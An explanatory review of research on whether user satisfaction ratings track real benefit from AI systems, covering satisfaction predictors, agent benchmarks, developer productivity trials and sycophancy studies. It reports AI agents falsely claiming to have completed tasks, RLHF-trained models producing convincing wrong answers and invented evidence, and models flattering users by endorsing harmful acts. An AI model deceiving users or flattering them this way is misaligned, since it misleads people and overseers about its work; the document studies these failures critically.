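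One way round this is to predict each person's ratings from their past ratings. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, using 6,474 replies that 90 people had rated from 1 to 5 during their own conversations about planning recipes, gifts, trips and ways of learning a skill. The method predicts a person's ratings in one kind of task from their ratings in the others. A language model compares replies the person rated 3 with those they rated 4, and 4s with 5s, and writes notes on what makes a reply acceptable or excellent to them. A judge model uses these notes to score the new replies, and a calibration step adjusts the scores so that they are spread out like the person's past ratings.

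The table compares this method with some of the alternatives. F1 measures how well each method finds dissatisfying replies, meaning those that users rated 3 or lower. It combines the share of flagged replies that were dissatisfying with the share of dissatisfying replies that the method flagged. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | F1 for dissatisfying replies |
|---|---|---|
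| SPUR-style rubric | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Judge model with no examples | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Score from the same user's most similar past turn | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Judge model with notes on the user | 0.36 | 0.37 |

Personal history clearly helps, but even the best method explains only about 13% of the variation in ratings (the square of its 0.36 correlation). Reusing an old score from the same user gives nearly as high a correlation. Much of the agreement may therefore come from knowing which users tend to give high ratings, which is little help in judging whether a particular reply was good. The notes seem to help more with finding dissatisfying replies.

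SPUR might have done better under other conditions. Wang and colleagues ran every method that uses a language model on the small Qwen3-8B, whereas the original SPUR used GPT-4. They also had to convert SPUR's yes-or-no answers into fours and threes, which limits how well it can match a five-point scale. Their own method reached a correlation of 0.42 on a subset of 20 users when run on the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. All the conversations were in Chinese, and many of the participants were students.

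Wang and colleagues then used their judge to rank new models. Each model wrote replies at 300 points in the recorded conversations, and the judge predicted how the original users would have rated them. Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked above GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No user rated any of these replies. Averaging over 300 replies reduces the effect of random errors in the judge, but it would not correct a consistent bias, such as rating long lists higher than users would. Wang and colleagues describe the benchmark as a way to screen models before testing them on people.

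### Agreement with experts

Agreement can be much higher when experts supply the ratings. *BoRP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a cheap way for Alibaba to score all the conversations on its chat service. It uses a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers the model computes while it processes text, instead of having the model write a verdict.

BoRP adds a positive prompt to one copy of the transcript and a negative prompt to another, then subtracts the negative version's hidden state from the positive version's. Both versions contain the same conversation, so most of what reflects its topic should cancel out. A regression trained on 700 sessions that experts scored by hand then converts the difference into a score from 1 to 5.

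BoRP's scores had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.73 for Qwen3-Max, a much larger model that wrote out its verdicts. A smaller version of BoRP also reached 0.73 and cost about $4 per 100,000 sessions, while Qwen3-Max cost $124. The lower cost makes it much more practical for a company to monitor every conversation.

The experts scored other people's conversations, using a rubric that a language model had drafted from conversations at the extremes and to which operations staff had added their own rules. Their agreement with one another was above 0.90, so their scores are reliable but not necessarily a valid measure of users' satisfaction. BoRP's 0.80 and the personalised study's 0.36 are different statistics from different data, so they can't be compared directly. Still, reproducing a trained expert's score is probably much easier than predicting the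 user's own.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a large study of ChatGPT conversations, used text classifiers to infer satisfaction, but they agreed only marginally with human ratings, according to *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025). Chatterji and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of inferring what a user feels from text alone.

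Gooding and Grefenstette looked for signs of satisfaction beyond the wording of the messages. They collected about 2,100 conversations from paid participants, who rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. They measured the pauses, how much the model repeated itself and how far the discussion moved away from the participant's goal. To measure that movement, they converted each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distances between the lists.

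They then took pairs of conversations with different ratings and tested how often each method picked the one with the higher rating. Guessing would be right half the time. A language model that read the full transcripts was right 70% of the time, the measurements alone 68%, and the two together 80%. So the text carries some information about satisfaction, and timing and repetition add to it. But even the combined method got one pair in five wrong, and leaving out pairs with equal ratings made the test easier.

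### A few ratings and many predictions

A weak predictor can still be useful if a developer corrects it with real ratings. In *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenHands, an agent that writes and edits software. Users could give one to five stars after each piece of work. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 people, but users rated only 1,747 sessions.

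Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict a session's rating from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages, whether the agent had misunderstood the request and whether anyone had pushed the finished code to a shared repository. In its simplest form, their estimate of average satisfaction is:

estimate = average prediction for unrated sessions + average of (rating − prediction) for rated sessions

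Suppose users rate 150 sessions and give them 4.1 stars on average, while the model predicts an average of 3.8 for the same sessions. The predictions are 0.3 too low on average. If the model predicts an average of 3.6 for 3,000 unrated sessions, the corrected estimate is 3.6 + 0.3 = 3.9. The ratings alone would have given 4.1.

The full version gives the predictions an adjustable weight λ:

estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

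When λ is 1, this is the simple formula. When λ is 0.5, the example gives 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.6 − 3.8) = 4.0, and when λ is 0, the predictions have no effect. The method calculates λ from the data so that a poor predictor has little influence.

The correction works only if rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. In the example, the predictions must also be 0.3 too low for people who gave no rating. If those people were disappointed and would have given 3.2 stars on average, the predictions for them are 0.4 too high, and the method reports 3.9 instead of 3.2.

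Chen and colleagues compared the two groups on all 15 features. The only sizeable difference was that users sent more messages in rated sessions. This is somewhat reassuring, but users whose sessions look alike in the log can still have different opinions of them.

Their claim about precision is also doubtful. They compared several versions of the agent and report that adding predictions to the ratings made the confidence intervals nearly 40% narrower on average. For instance, when Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratings alone were compatible with a change in satisfaction between a 4% fall and a 12% rise. Adding the predictions narrowed this to a rise of 2% to 8%.

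The predictions should not have narrowed the intervals that much. With plenty of unrated sessions, this kind of correction multiplies an interval's width by about √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and ratings. The best predictor had a correlation of 0.29, which should make intervals about 4% narrower. A 40% reduction would require a correlation of about 0.8, and the 61.5% reduction reported for the two Claude models would require about 0.92.

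One possible explanation is that the predictor had been trained on the same rated sessions that were used to correct it. The best predictor was a random forest, which can fit its training data so closely that it looks far more accurate there than on new sessions. The paper describes using held-out sessions to calculate the 0.29, but doesn't describe doing so when it compares agents. Logistic regression, which usually fits its training data less closely, narrowed the intervals by only 3% to 5.5%, close to what its correlation of 0.24 would imply.

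The findings that became statistically significant only after predictions were added therefore need checking. They include Claude Sonnet 4's advantage over its predecessor and a small benefit from showing users the agent's plan. By contrast, users rated the agent about 7.5% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, and that difference was significant using the human ratings alone.

### When ratings and predictions disagree

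*From Metrics to Meaning*, by Zhao, Patterson and colleagues at Amazon, studies a chatbot that answers questions from source articles. The team had a language model score the chatbot's answers on six qualities, such as whether the sources supported them and whether they covered the whole question. They then learned how these scores related to thumbs up and thumbs down, and used that relationship to predict feedback for questions that nobody had rated.

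They used this to judge an update to the chatbot. They estimated from the 134 rated questions in their sample that the update had improved feedback by 0.164, but from the predictions for 3,302 questions that it had made feedback worse by 0.059. Both results were statistically significant. For one theme that the update was meant to improve, both methods showed that feedback had got worse, but the estimated fall was 0.362 from the ratings and only 0.029 from the predictions.

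Zhao and colleagues trust the predictions more than the ratings, because users rated fewer than 5% of answers and people with strong reactions may be more likely to leave a rating. They may be right, but they could learn the link between the six qualities and feedback only from people who left ratings, and their method assumes that the link is the same for people who didn't. If people with strong reactions are more likely to rate, that assumption may be false.

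The ratings are also fragile. Without Zhao and colleagues' adjustments for differences between users, the share of thumbs up fell slightly across the two full months, from 10 of 58 ratings in February to 31 of 212 in March. To find out which estimate is more accurate, Amazon would probably have to randomly select some silent users and persuade most of them to answer.

### Long sessions and return visits

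Behaviour logs cover all users, including those who never give feedback. A company can count how long people stay, how many messages they send and how often they return, but these counts are hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues point out that a long session can reflect immersion or confusion, and that return visits happen too late to guide rapid changes to a product.

In the coding study's rated sessions, people who used the agent with Claude Sonnet 4 and no visible plan sent 19.2 messages on average. With GPT-5, people sent 13.5, and ratings fell. When the agent showed its plan, people sent 13.2, and ratings seem to have risen slightly. Chen and colleagues interpret the shorter GPT-5 sessions as people giving up, whereas people who saw a plan may have had less to correct. The drop in messages with a visible plan could be due to chance, but a developer who saw only the message counts would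 have no reason to treat the two changes differently.

The meaning of these signals also depends on the task. Across all the conversations Gooding and Grefenstette studied, users tended to be less satisfied when there were more turns. People who were troubleshooting were less satisfied when the conversation drifted from their goal, but drift was only weakly related to satisfaction when people were brainstorming.

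Return visits are a similarly unreliable sign of satisfaction. The airline's traveller will come back on day eleven because the refund hasn't arrived, and a dashboard that counts returning users will record this as a success. Other people return because their employer pays for the tool or because they know of nothing better. Researchers can check whether a short-term signal predicts long-term use, but that helps only if long-term use is a sign of benefit.

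Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan examine a deeper version of this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They imagine a platform that wants to make its users better off but can observe only what they do. Its users have inconsistent preferences. A deliberate part of the mind (System 2) judges whether another item is worth the time, but an impulsive part (System 1) sometimes continues whatever System 2 decides.

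A simplified version shows what follows. Each item is worth v to the user until she has had enough, and nothing afterwards. Each item also costs her c in time that she could have spent on something else. After each worthwhile item, there is a probability q that the next one will be worthwhile too. Once she has had enough, she would like to stop, but at each step there is a probability p that impulse keeps her going. On average:

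session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − c)/(1 − q) − c·p/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the worthwhile items, and the second covers the ones she consumes on impulse. The table uses v = 3 and c = 1.

| Version of the platform | Worthwhile items | Impulsive items | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More worthwhile material | 14 | 0 | 14 | 28 |
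| More tempting material | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| Even more tempting material | 5 | 19 | 24 | −9 |

The second and third versions have the same average session length, but one nearly triples the user's benefit and the other almost eliminates it. The platform cannot tell from average length alone which it has built. If it keeps making its material more tempting, sessions lengthen until the benefit turns negative. At that point the deliberate part of the user's mind decides not to open the app, and she abruptly quits. Until then, her return visits show only that she expects some benefit, and may not show even that if she also opens the app on impulse.

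The model was designed for media feeds, where seeing the next item takes almost no effort. Someone fixing a spreadsheet with an AI model has to think of each request, so impulse probably matters less. It may matter more on a companion app that ends every reply with a question or messages users who have been away.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues compared users' engagement to their stated preferences on Twitter (now X). Twitter ranked posts partly by how likely each user was to reply, like or otherwise engage with them. The researchers collected posts from participants' ranked feeds and from feeds that showed the newest posts first, then asked participants how the posts made them feel and whether they wanted to see such posts.

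The ranked feed showed more angry posts and more posts attacking the other political side, and participants said these posts made them feel worse about that side. They did not prefer the political posts that the ranking picked. People may reply to a post because it infuriates them, and the ranking counts that reply as engagement.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking the posts by what people said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it may also have reinforced echo chambers. Someone may sincerely say that she doesn't want to see her opponents' posts, but on reflection want a feed that sometimes shows her a good argument against her views.

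## Do satisfied users get what they came for?

The airline's traveller couldn't see whether her refund had been filed, whereas people who rate a tweet can read the tweet. Researchers need an independent record of the outcome to find out how often satisfied customers leave without what they wanted.

Bodhwani and colleagues had such a record for GAUGE, their study at Amazon. They used τ²-bench, a test in which AI agents serve simulated customers of an online shop and an airline. The agents can look up and change entries in a mock database, and a program then checks whether the database ended up in the correct state. GAUGE audits a shortcut that developers often use to choose between versions of an agent. They let one language model play the customers and another score the transcripts, then release the version with the highest score.

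### Forty satisfying conversations

The three human raters scored their 150 transcripts from 1 to 7 without knowing how the tasks had turned out. They gave 40 a combined rating of 5 or more, but the agent had failed the task in 23 of those (57.5%). In one, a customer wanted to change all his pending T-shirt orders to purple. The agent never changed one of the orders but told him that it had made both changes. He left happy, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5.

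The researchers picked a sample with many failures, so the 57.5% failure rate doesn't show that most satisfying conversations fail in practice. Of all 150 conversations, 86 had failed (57.3%), as had 63 of the 110 that the panel rated below 5 (also 57.3%). Knowing that the panel liked a conversation therefore didn't help predict whether it had failed. If only 10% of the tasks in the sample had failed, equally uninformative ratings would have looked excellent, because only about 10% of satisfying conversations would have failed.

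The rest of the scale was no more useful. The correlation between ratings and success was −0.15, not statistically distinguishable from zero. The panel's ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return predicted success about as badly, and mostly seem to reflect the same general impression. A PARADISE regression on ratings like these would give task success a weight of about zero.

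But with a sample of only forty, the true failure rate among conversations that such a panel likes could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 71%, so the ratings might still be modestly informative.

### A judge that checks the work

Bodhwani and colleagues also collected about 3,700 conversations from 25 agent configurations, built from 14 models by six companies. This was too many for the panel to score, so language models scored them in two ways. In one, the model played an ordinary shopper, saw only the messages a customer would see, and rated how the conversation felt. In the other, it played an operations supervisor who also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database, and it was told to put company policy and solving the problem ahead of politeness.

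| Who judged | Failure rate among conversations with high scores | Failure rate among all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model playing a shopper | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model playing a supervisor | 20.0% | 40.2% |

The supervisor's approval halved the risk of failure, while the shopper's reduced it by about a fifth. Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than the judge's ability. That is plausible, but the supervisor had more evidence and also answered a different question, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed. A shopper who could see the database might have done nearly as well.

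The paper also reports that 24.1% of satisfying conversations failed in the shop domain and 62.1% in the airline domain. The airline figure comes from the model playing a shopper, and the shop figure appears to as well. Like the 57.5%, these rates are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't give each domain's overall failure rate. The shopper's satisfaction would be a fairly informative sign of success if 80% of all airline tasks failed, but an uninformative one if 62% did.

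A similar check weakens one of the paper's robustness tests. The researchers suspected that an overly agreeable simulated customer might be causing the result, so they reran part of the study with GPT-5.4 as the customer. In the rerun, 69.8% of the conversations that satisfied the customer had failed. The paper compares this with a 20% ceiling for a sound release test and concludes the problem persists. But 79% of all conversations in the rerun had failed, so satisfaction was again slightly informative.

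### Choosing between agents

A developer usually wants to know which agent is better, not whether a particular conversation succeeded. The supervisor's scores worked well for this. The average scores for each agent ranked the 25 configurations in almost the same order as the database checks did, with a correlation of 0.94.

The shopper's average satisfaction with each agent also tracks the agent's success rate more closely than the paper's emphasis suggests, with a correlation of about 0.84 when calculated from the paper's figures. A more capable model tends to be both more pleasant and more successful, so the averages rise together even if a satisfying conversation is only slightly more likely to have succeeded than an unsatisfying one. But one configuration of Qwen3-32B and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same average satisfaction (5.60 and 5.56), although Qwen3-32B completed 37% of its tasks and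 GPT-5.4 completed 77%.

Rankings were also much less reliable when the agents had similar success rates. Among pairs whose success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, the supervisor preferred the worse agent 31% of the time, compared with less than 1% for other pairs and the 50% expected from random guessing. This is a serious weakness because a developer deciding whether to release an update is often comparing two similar agents. Some of the 31% may not be real errors, however. The measured success rates are uncertain by several points, so the database checks may sometimes have ranked a close pair in the wrong order.

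Bodhwani and colleagues tried several fixes. Adjusting the scores for the simulated customers' personalities, which ranged from cooperative to rude, raised the correlation with success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to make the adjustment. On a personality left out of that data, the correlation fell to 0.68. Averaging four judges left the error on close pairs at 31%, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Refusing to rank a pair when the gap in scores was within the noise cut the error to 14.8%, but left at least half of the close pairs unranked.

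A free check of whether the conversation had run to its end caught agents that broke off partway, but these made up only 3.5% of the failures among the 25 configurations. The judges may also have given higher scores to agents from their own model family. The gap between Claude agents' scores and other agents' scores was 0.75 points more favourable to Claude when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge than when GPT-5.5 was, though this doesn't show which judge was biased. The researchers recommend using cheap scores for routine checks and repeating the full database audit whenever the judge, the simulated customers or the set of agents changes.

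### What the raters could have known

The panel's result is weaker evidence about real customers than it first appears. The panel members hadn't asked for anything, so their ratings measure observers' approval. They were also told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and warned that an agent could feel great without solving the problem. Such ratings may well be unrelated to success. But a real customer who wants purple T-shirts will probably count it against the agent if she notices that one is still blue.

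The transcripts were unusual too. The paper breaks the panel's ratings down by 12 settings of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, four of which the researchers had deliberately crippled. Three of these severely limited the length of each reply, which can cut a message off in the middle, and the panel rated them lower on average than any of the eight working settings. The fourth ended every conversation after six steps. It never completed a task, but its average rating, 4.64, was higher than those of all but one of the working settings. Each average covers only about a dozen conversations, but the panel seems to have noticed failures only when they showed up in the text.

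Success in τ²-bench also differs slightly from the customer getting what she came for. An agent passes if the database ends up as company policy requires. If a customer talks the agent into a refund that the rules forbid, she gets her money and the agent fails. Cases like this would make satisfaction look like a worse measure of customer benefit than it is.

Maths tutoring gives a more direct test, because the people who rated the help were the ones who needed it. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) paid online workers to choose a difficult problem and work on it with one of nine models. The workers then rated the tutor from 1 to 10 and submitted an answer. Bodhwani and colleagues examined 50 of these conversations. Workers rated the tutor 8 or higher in 31 of them, and 12 of those 31 answers (38.7%) were wrong.

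The paper doesn't report how many of the 50 answers were wrong overall, but about 34% were wrong in the full set of 427 conversations, which suggests that high ratings were no sign of a right answer here either. With only 31 conversations, though, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 56%. The averages for the nine models don't settle the question, because the correlation between ratings and users' success rates is only about 0.1 across all nine but nearly 0.6 without Phi-3 medium, whose users rated it low but got 79% of their answers right. A right answer is also an imperfect measure of benefit in tutoring, since a student can copy one without learning anything.

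One worker gave 10 out of 10 to a tutor that got the answer wrong. The problem was to count the passes when each of 11 players passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but then congratulated the worker on a total of 165, when the correct total is 30 times 11, or 330. The worker could have caught this mistake with more care or more confidence in maths. The T-shirt customer could not have caught his, because nothing in his chat showed that one order was unchanged.

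### Developers who thought they were faster

Experts can also misjudge how much an AI tool has helped them. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced software developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they usually used a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

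Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut the time by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but even the low end contradicts what the developers believed.

These developers could read the code, run it and see whether a colleague accepted it. But they could not check whether AI had saved them time, because they did each task only once and did not see how long the same task would have taken without it. The trial measured beliefs about speed, not satisfaction, and a developer might reasonably be satisfied with a tool that makes work slower but less tiring. But if she is satisfied because she thinks it saves her time, her satisfaction is based on a mistake.

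The slowdown finding applies to early-2025 tools. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though a slowdown can't be ruled out for either group. METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It now thinks a real speed-up is likely but can't say how large.

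Developers' own estimates have grown much faster than the measured ones. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, they typically said that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The survey could not check either claim. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial or because their work is different.

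### Wrong answers that look right

If people can't reliably spot a model's failures, training it on their approval might make those failures even harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked people to judge whether the answers and programs were correct. The judges had three minutes for a passage of several thousand words and ten minutes for a program, which they could run on their own test cases.

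Training raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share that were correct barely changed. Wen and colleagues also found that, when the models got a question wrong both before and after training, people accepted 29.6% of the wrong programs before training and 47.9% after. For questions about passages, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote tangled programs that passed the few simple tests people tried.

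Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected and reran one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. In a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, they add that they don't dispute the general idea that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

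The study is therefore poor evidence that ordinary training has this effect. The critique still seems to leave intact the narrower finding that people who have a few minutes to check answers accept many wrong ones, and accept more when the answers are well presented. The judges had relevant experience and earned more for being right, so an ordinary user who is happy with a fluent summary may have checked it less carefully than they did.

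### Satisfied patients

Patients, like users of AI models, rate services whose quality they can't fully judge, and medicine has a longer record of this problem. According to *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review of the research, Fenton and colleagues found in 2012 that the most satisfied patients made fewer visits to emergency departments. But their treatment and prescriptions cost more, and they were more likely to be admitted to hospital and to die.

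This doesn't show that pleasing patients harms them. People with serious illnesses see doctors more often, their care costs more and they are more likely to die, and they may be grateful for the attention. *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction of Patient Satisfaction* found, in a national survey of 10,157 Americans, that people whose care cost more were more satisfied. But it also found that healthier people were more satisfied, which makes it harder to explain satisfied patients' higher death rate by serious illness.

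Other results are favourable. The same review describes a study by Boulding and colleagues that linked satisfaction with hospital care and discharge planning to fewer readmissions within 30 days. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites research showing that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores, largely because patients needed less care afterwards.

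The conflict may partly come from what patients can observe. They usually can't tell whether they needed their tablets, but they can tell whether a nurse explained how to take them, and that explanation probably affects whether they end up back in hospital.

### When satisfaction should track success

A simple model helps to explain why satisfaction tracks success in some settings and not in others. Let f be the share of tasks that fail, and d the share of those failures that users notice before they give a rating. Suppose that users who notice a failure are never satisfied, and that unnoticed failures please people as often as successes do. Then:

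failure rate among satisfied users = f(1 − d) / (1 − f·d)

If nobody notices any failures, d is 0 and the formula gives f, so tasks fail as often for satisfied users as for users overall. This is what happened with the GAUGE panel. If the same 57.3% of tasks had failed but people had noticed half of the failures, the failure rate among satisfied users would have been 40%. If they had noticed nine in ten, it would have been 12%.

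Users notice more failures when they can see the outcome. Someone who asks for a formula to add up a column of known figures can tell at once whether the total is right. It also helps if the outcome appears quickly, because it can't affect a rating the user has already given. A mistake in a tax return, for example, may stay hidden for years after the user has rated the answer. Developers can sometimes get round this by asking again later, once the outcome is known.

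Users also need the skill and time to recognise a failure. This is a particular problem with AI models because people often ask them for help with things they can't do themselves. A maths teacher would have spotted the error in the passing problem, but she would have had less reason to ask for a tutor. Even skilled users will struggle to judge success if it depends on a comparison they never get to make, as the developers in METR's trial did when they estimated how much time they had saved.

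A developer can change some of these conditions. The airline could take the refund's status directly from its database and show it above the rating button, so the traveller would see "no refund filed" before she gave five stars.

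## Do people prefer answers that flatter them, and is that preference genuine?

Some questions can't be checked against a database. Suppose a woman keeps her birthday party small and doesn't invite her brother, who is hurt. She asks a chatbot whether she did anything wrong. It replies that she set a healthy boundary and that his feelings are his to manage, and she gives the answer five stars. Unlike the airline's traveller, she knows what happened, but she may like the answer mainly because it takes her side.

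Researchers use "sycophancy" to mean agreeing with or flattering users when accuracy or the users' interests call for something else. Telling a user she did nothing wrong isn't sycophantic if it's true, so measuring sycophancy requires an independent judgement of whether the user deserved the agreement.

### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others on three sets of text. The first was 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The second was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, chosen because the forum had decided that they were. The third was 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such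 as lying about when one had sent some documents.

For the advice requests and the harmful statements, GPT-4o labelled each reply as endorsing what the person had done, rejecting it or doing neither. The main measure is the share of endorsements among the replies that either endorsed or rejected it. For the forum posts, the models gave a verdict directly.

The main finding is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports this as a relative difference, saying a chatbot is 49% more likely than a person to affirm the user's view. A newsletter, *When the Robot is a Suck-Up*, reports it as a difference of 49 percentage points.

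The newsletter is right. An earlier version of the paper, which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) posted under the same title, lists the counts for the advice requests. Among replies that took a clear side, humans endorsed the person's action 39.1% of the time and the models 87.4% on average. The models' rate was 48 points higher, more than twice the human rate. If the 49% were a relative increase, the models' rate would have been about 58%.

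The 49-point figure appears to be the average of three gaps: 48 points for the advice requests, 51 for the forum posts and 47 for the harmful statements. Only the 48 compares the models with human advisers. The human endorsement rate for the forum posts is zero because the researchers selected posts that the forum had condemned. The harmful statements seem to have had no human replies, so the 47 is just the percentage that the models endorsed.

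Even the 48-point gap depends on leaving out the replies that took no clear side, which were the majority. The preprint's counts for the advice requests show what happens when they are included:

| Reply to the person's action | Human advisers | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly endorsed it | 12% | 25% |
| Clearly rejected it | 19% | 3% |
| Neither | 68% | 72% |

Counted this way, the models endorsed people's actions twice as often as humans did, but the gap is only 13 points. The models also told people they were wrong less often than humans did, and that difference was just as large. The human advisers may be blunter than most people, including the woman's friends, since many of the answers were the most popular comments on Reddit, where writers face no consequences for a harsh verdict.

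Among clear replies to the harmful statements, the endorsement rate also varied by model, from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. Cheng and colleagues ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer models.

### What agreement does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum. In each, Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Some participants read GPT-4o's supportive reply, and others read a critical one that followed the forum's reasoning. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified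 or unjustified.

The table shows the estimated difference between the supportive and critical replies, in points on seven-point scales.

| Participants' answers | Imagined quarrel (first experiment) | Imagined quarrel (second experiment) | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| I would try to repair things | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| The reply was of high quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
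| I would use this adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who read the supportive reply also trusted its source more. Repairing things meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing their own behaviour. Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the supportive one.

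These effects are large, especially the one on people's certainty that they were right. But the experiments compared support with condemnation and included no neutral reply, partly because the researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore can't show whether the supportive replies made people more certain, the critical ones made them less certain, or both.

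This matters most in the experiment about people's own quarrels, because the researchers asked for ambiguous ones. The critical model condemned users whatever they had done, so it was no more honest than the supportive model. Someone who had behaved well would have had good reason to rate it lower. In the imagined quarrels, a crowd had at least judged the writer to be wrong.

Criticism also lowered ratings only modestly. Supportive answers raised the quality rating by 0.46 points, or about 9%, in the live chats, which implies that the critical model still averaged roughly 5 out of 7. People can evidently give a decent rating to a model that tells them they behaved badly. But a difference of half a point is still enough to decide which of two similar versions a developer releases.

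### Adding flattery to an ordinary model

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, included an ordinary model, which the *Science* experiments lacked. They ran GPT-5.4-mini as four personas. The default had no special instructions. The "objective" persona was instructed to judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate and stay respectful. The other two were instructed to flatter, one mildly and one strongly.

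Naveed and Fain first measured the personas' behaviour on standard tests. In one, they gave the model both sides of the same quarrel in separate requests and counted how often it told both people that they had done nothing wrong. In another, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer to a factual question. Naveed and Fain then randomly assigned 200 people to talk with one of the personas about three policy questions: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale.

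| Persona | Cleared both sides of a quarrel | Gave the right answer after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 19.4% | 81.9% | −0.64 |
| Default | 24.6% | 59.6% | 0 |
| Mildly flattering | 40.7% | 44.7% | −0.17 |
| Strongly flattering | 62.7% | 8.7% | −0.12 |

The last two satisfaction figures follow from the gaps Naveed and Fain report between the objective persona and each of the others. Neither flattering persona differed significantly from the default. People also rated the objective persona 0.78 points less respectful and 0.52 points less trustworthy than the default.

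So people disliked losing the default's agreeableness, but adding more didn't make them more satisfied. One explanation is that the default already flatters people about as much as they enjoy. In 95% of the comparisons that weren't ties in a separate test, the default gave warmer feedback on a piece of work after the user claimed to like it. The flattering personas did so slightly less often. Satisfaction with the default also had little room to rise, since it already averaged 4.41 out of 5. But with only about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a small gain from the extra flattery, or a small loss if people found it irritating.

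The "accuracy-approval gap" in the title needs careful reading because it combines results from two different tests. The accuracy scores come from benchmarks, while the satisfaction ratings come from policy discussions that had no right answer. Participants gave lower ratings to a persona that stuck to correct answers on the benchmarks. As Naveed and Fain acknowledge, participants never chose a false answer over a true one.

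The study also can't show whether people disliked the objective persona's disagreement or the way it expressed it, because the instructions changed both. Cheng and colleagues tested tone separately in their first experiment, giving both the supportive and the critical replies either a warm, chatty tone or a neutral, machine-like one. Tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt, how they rated the reply's quality or whether they would return. In the live chats, both versions of GPT-4o had instructions to be polite and empathetic, and people still preferred the one that agreed with them. Agreement therefore seems to matter more than tone, at least over a few minutes. But the first experiment may understate the value of warmth, because participants were imagining a stranger's quarrel and didn't need comforting.

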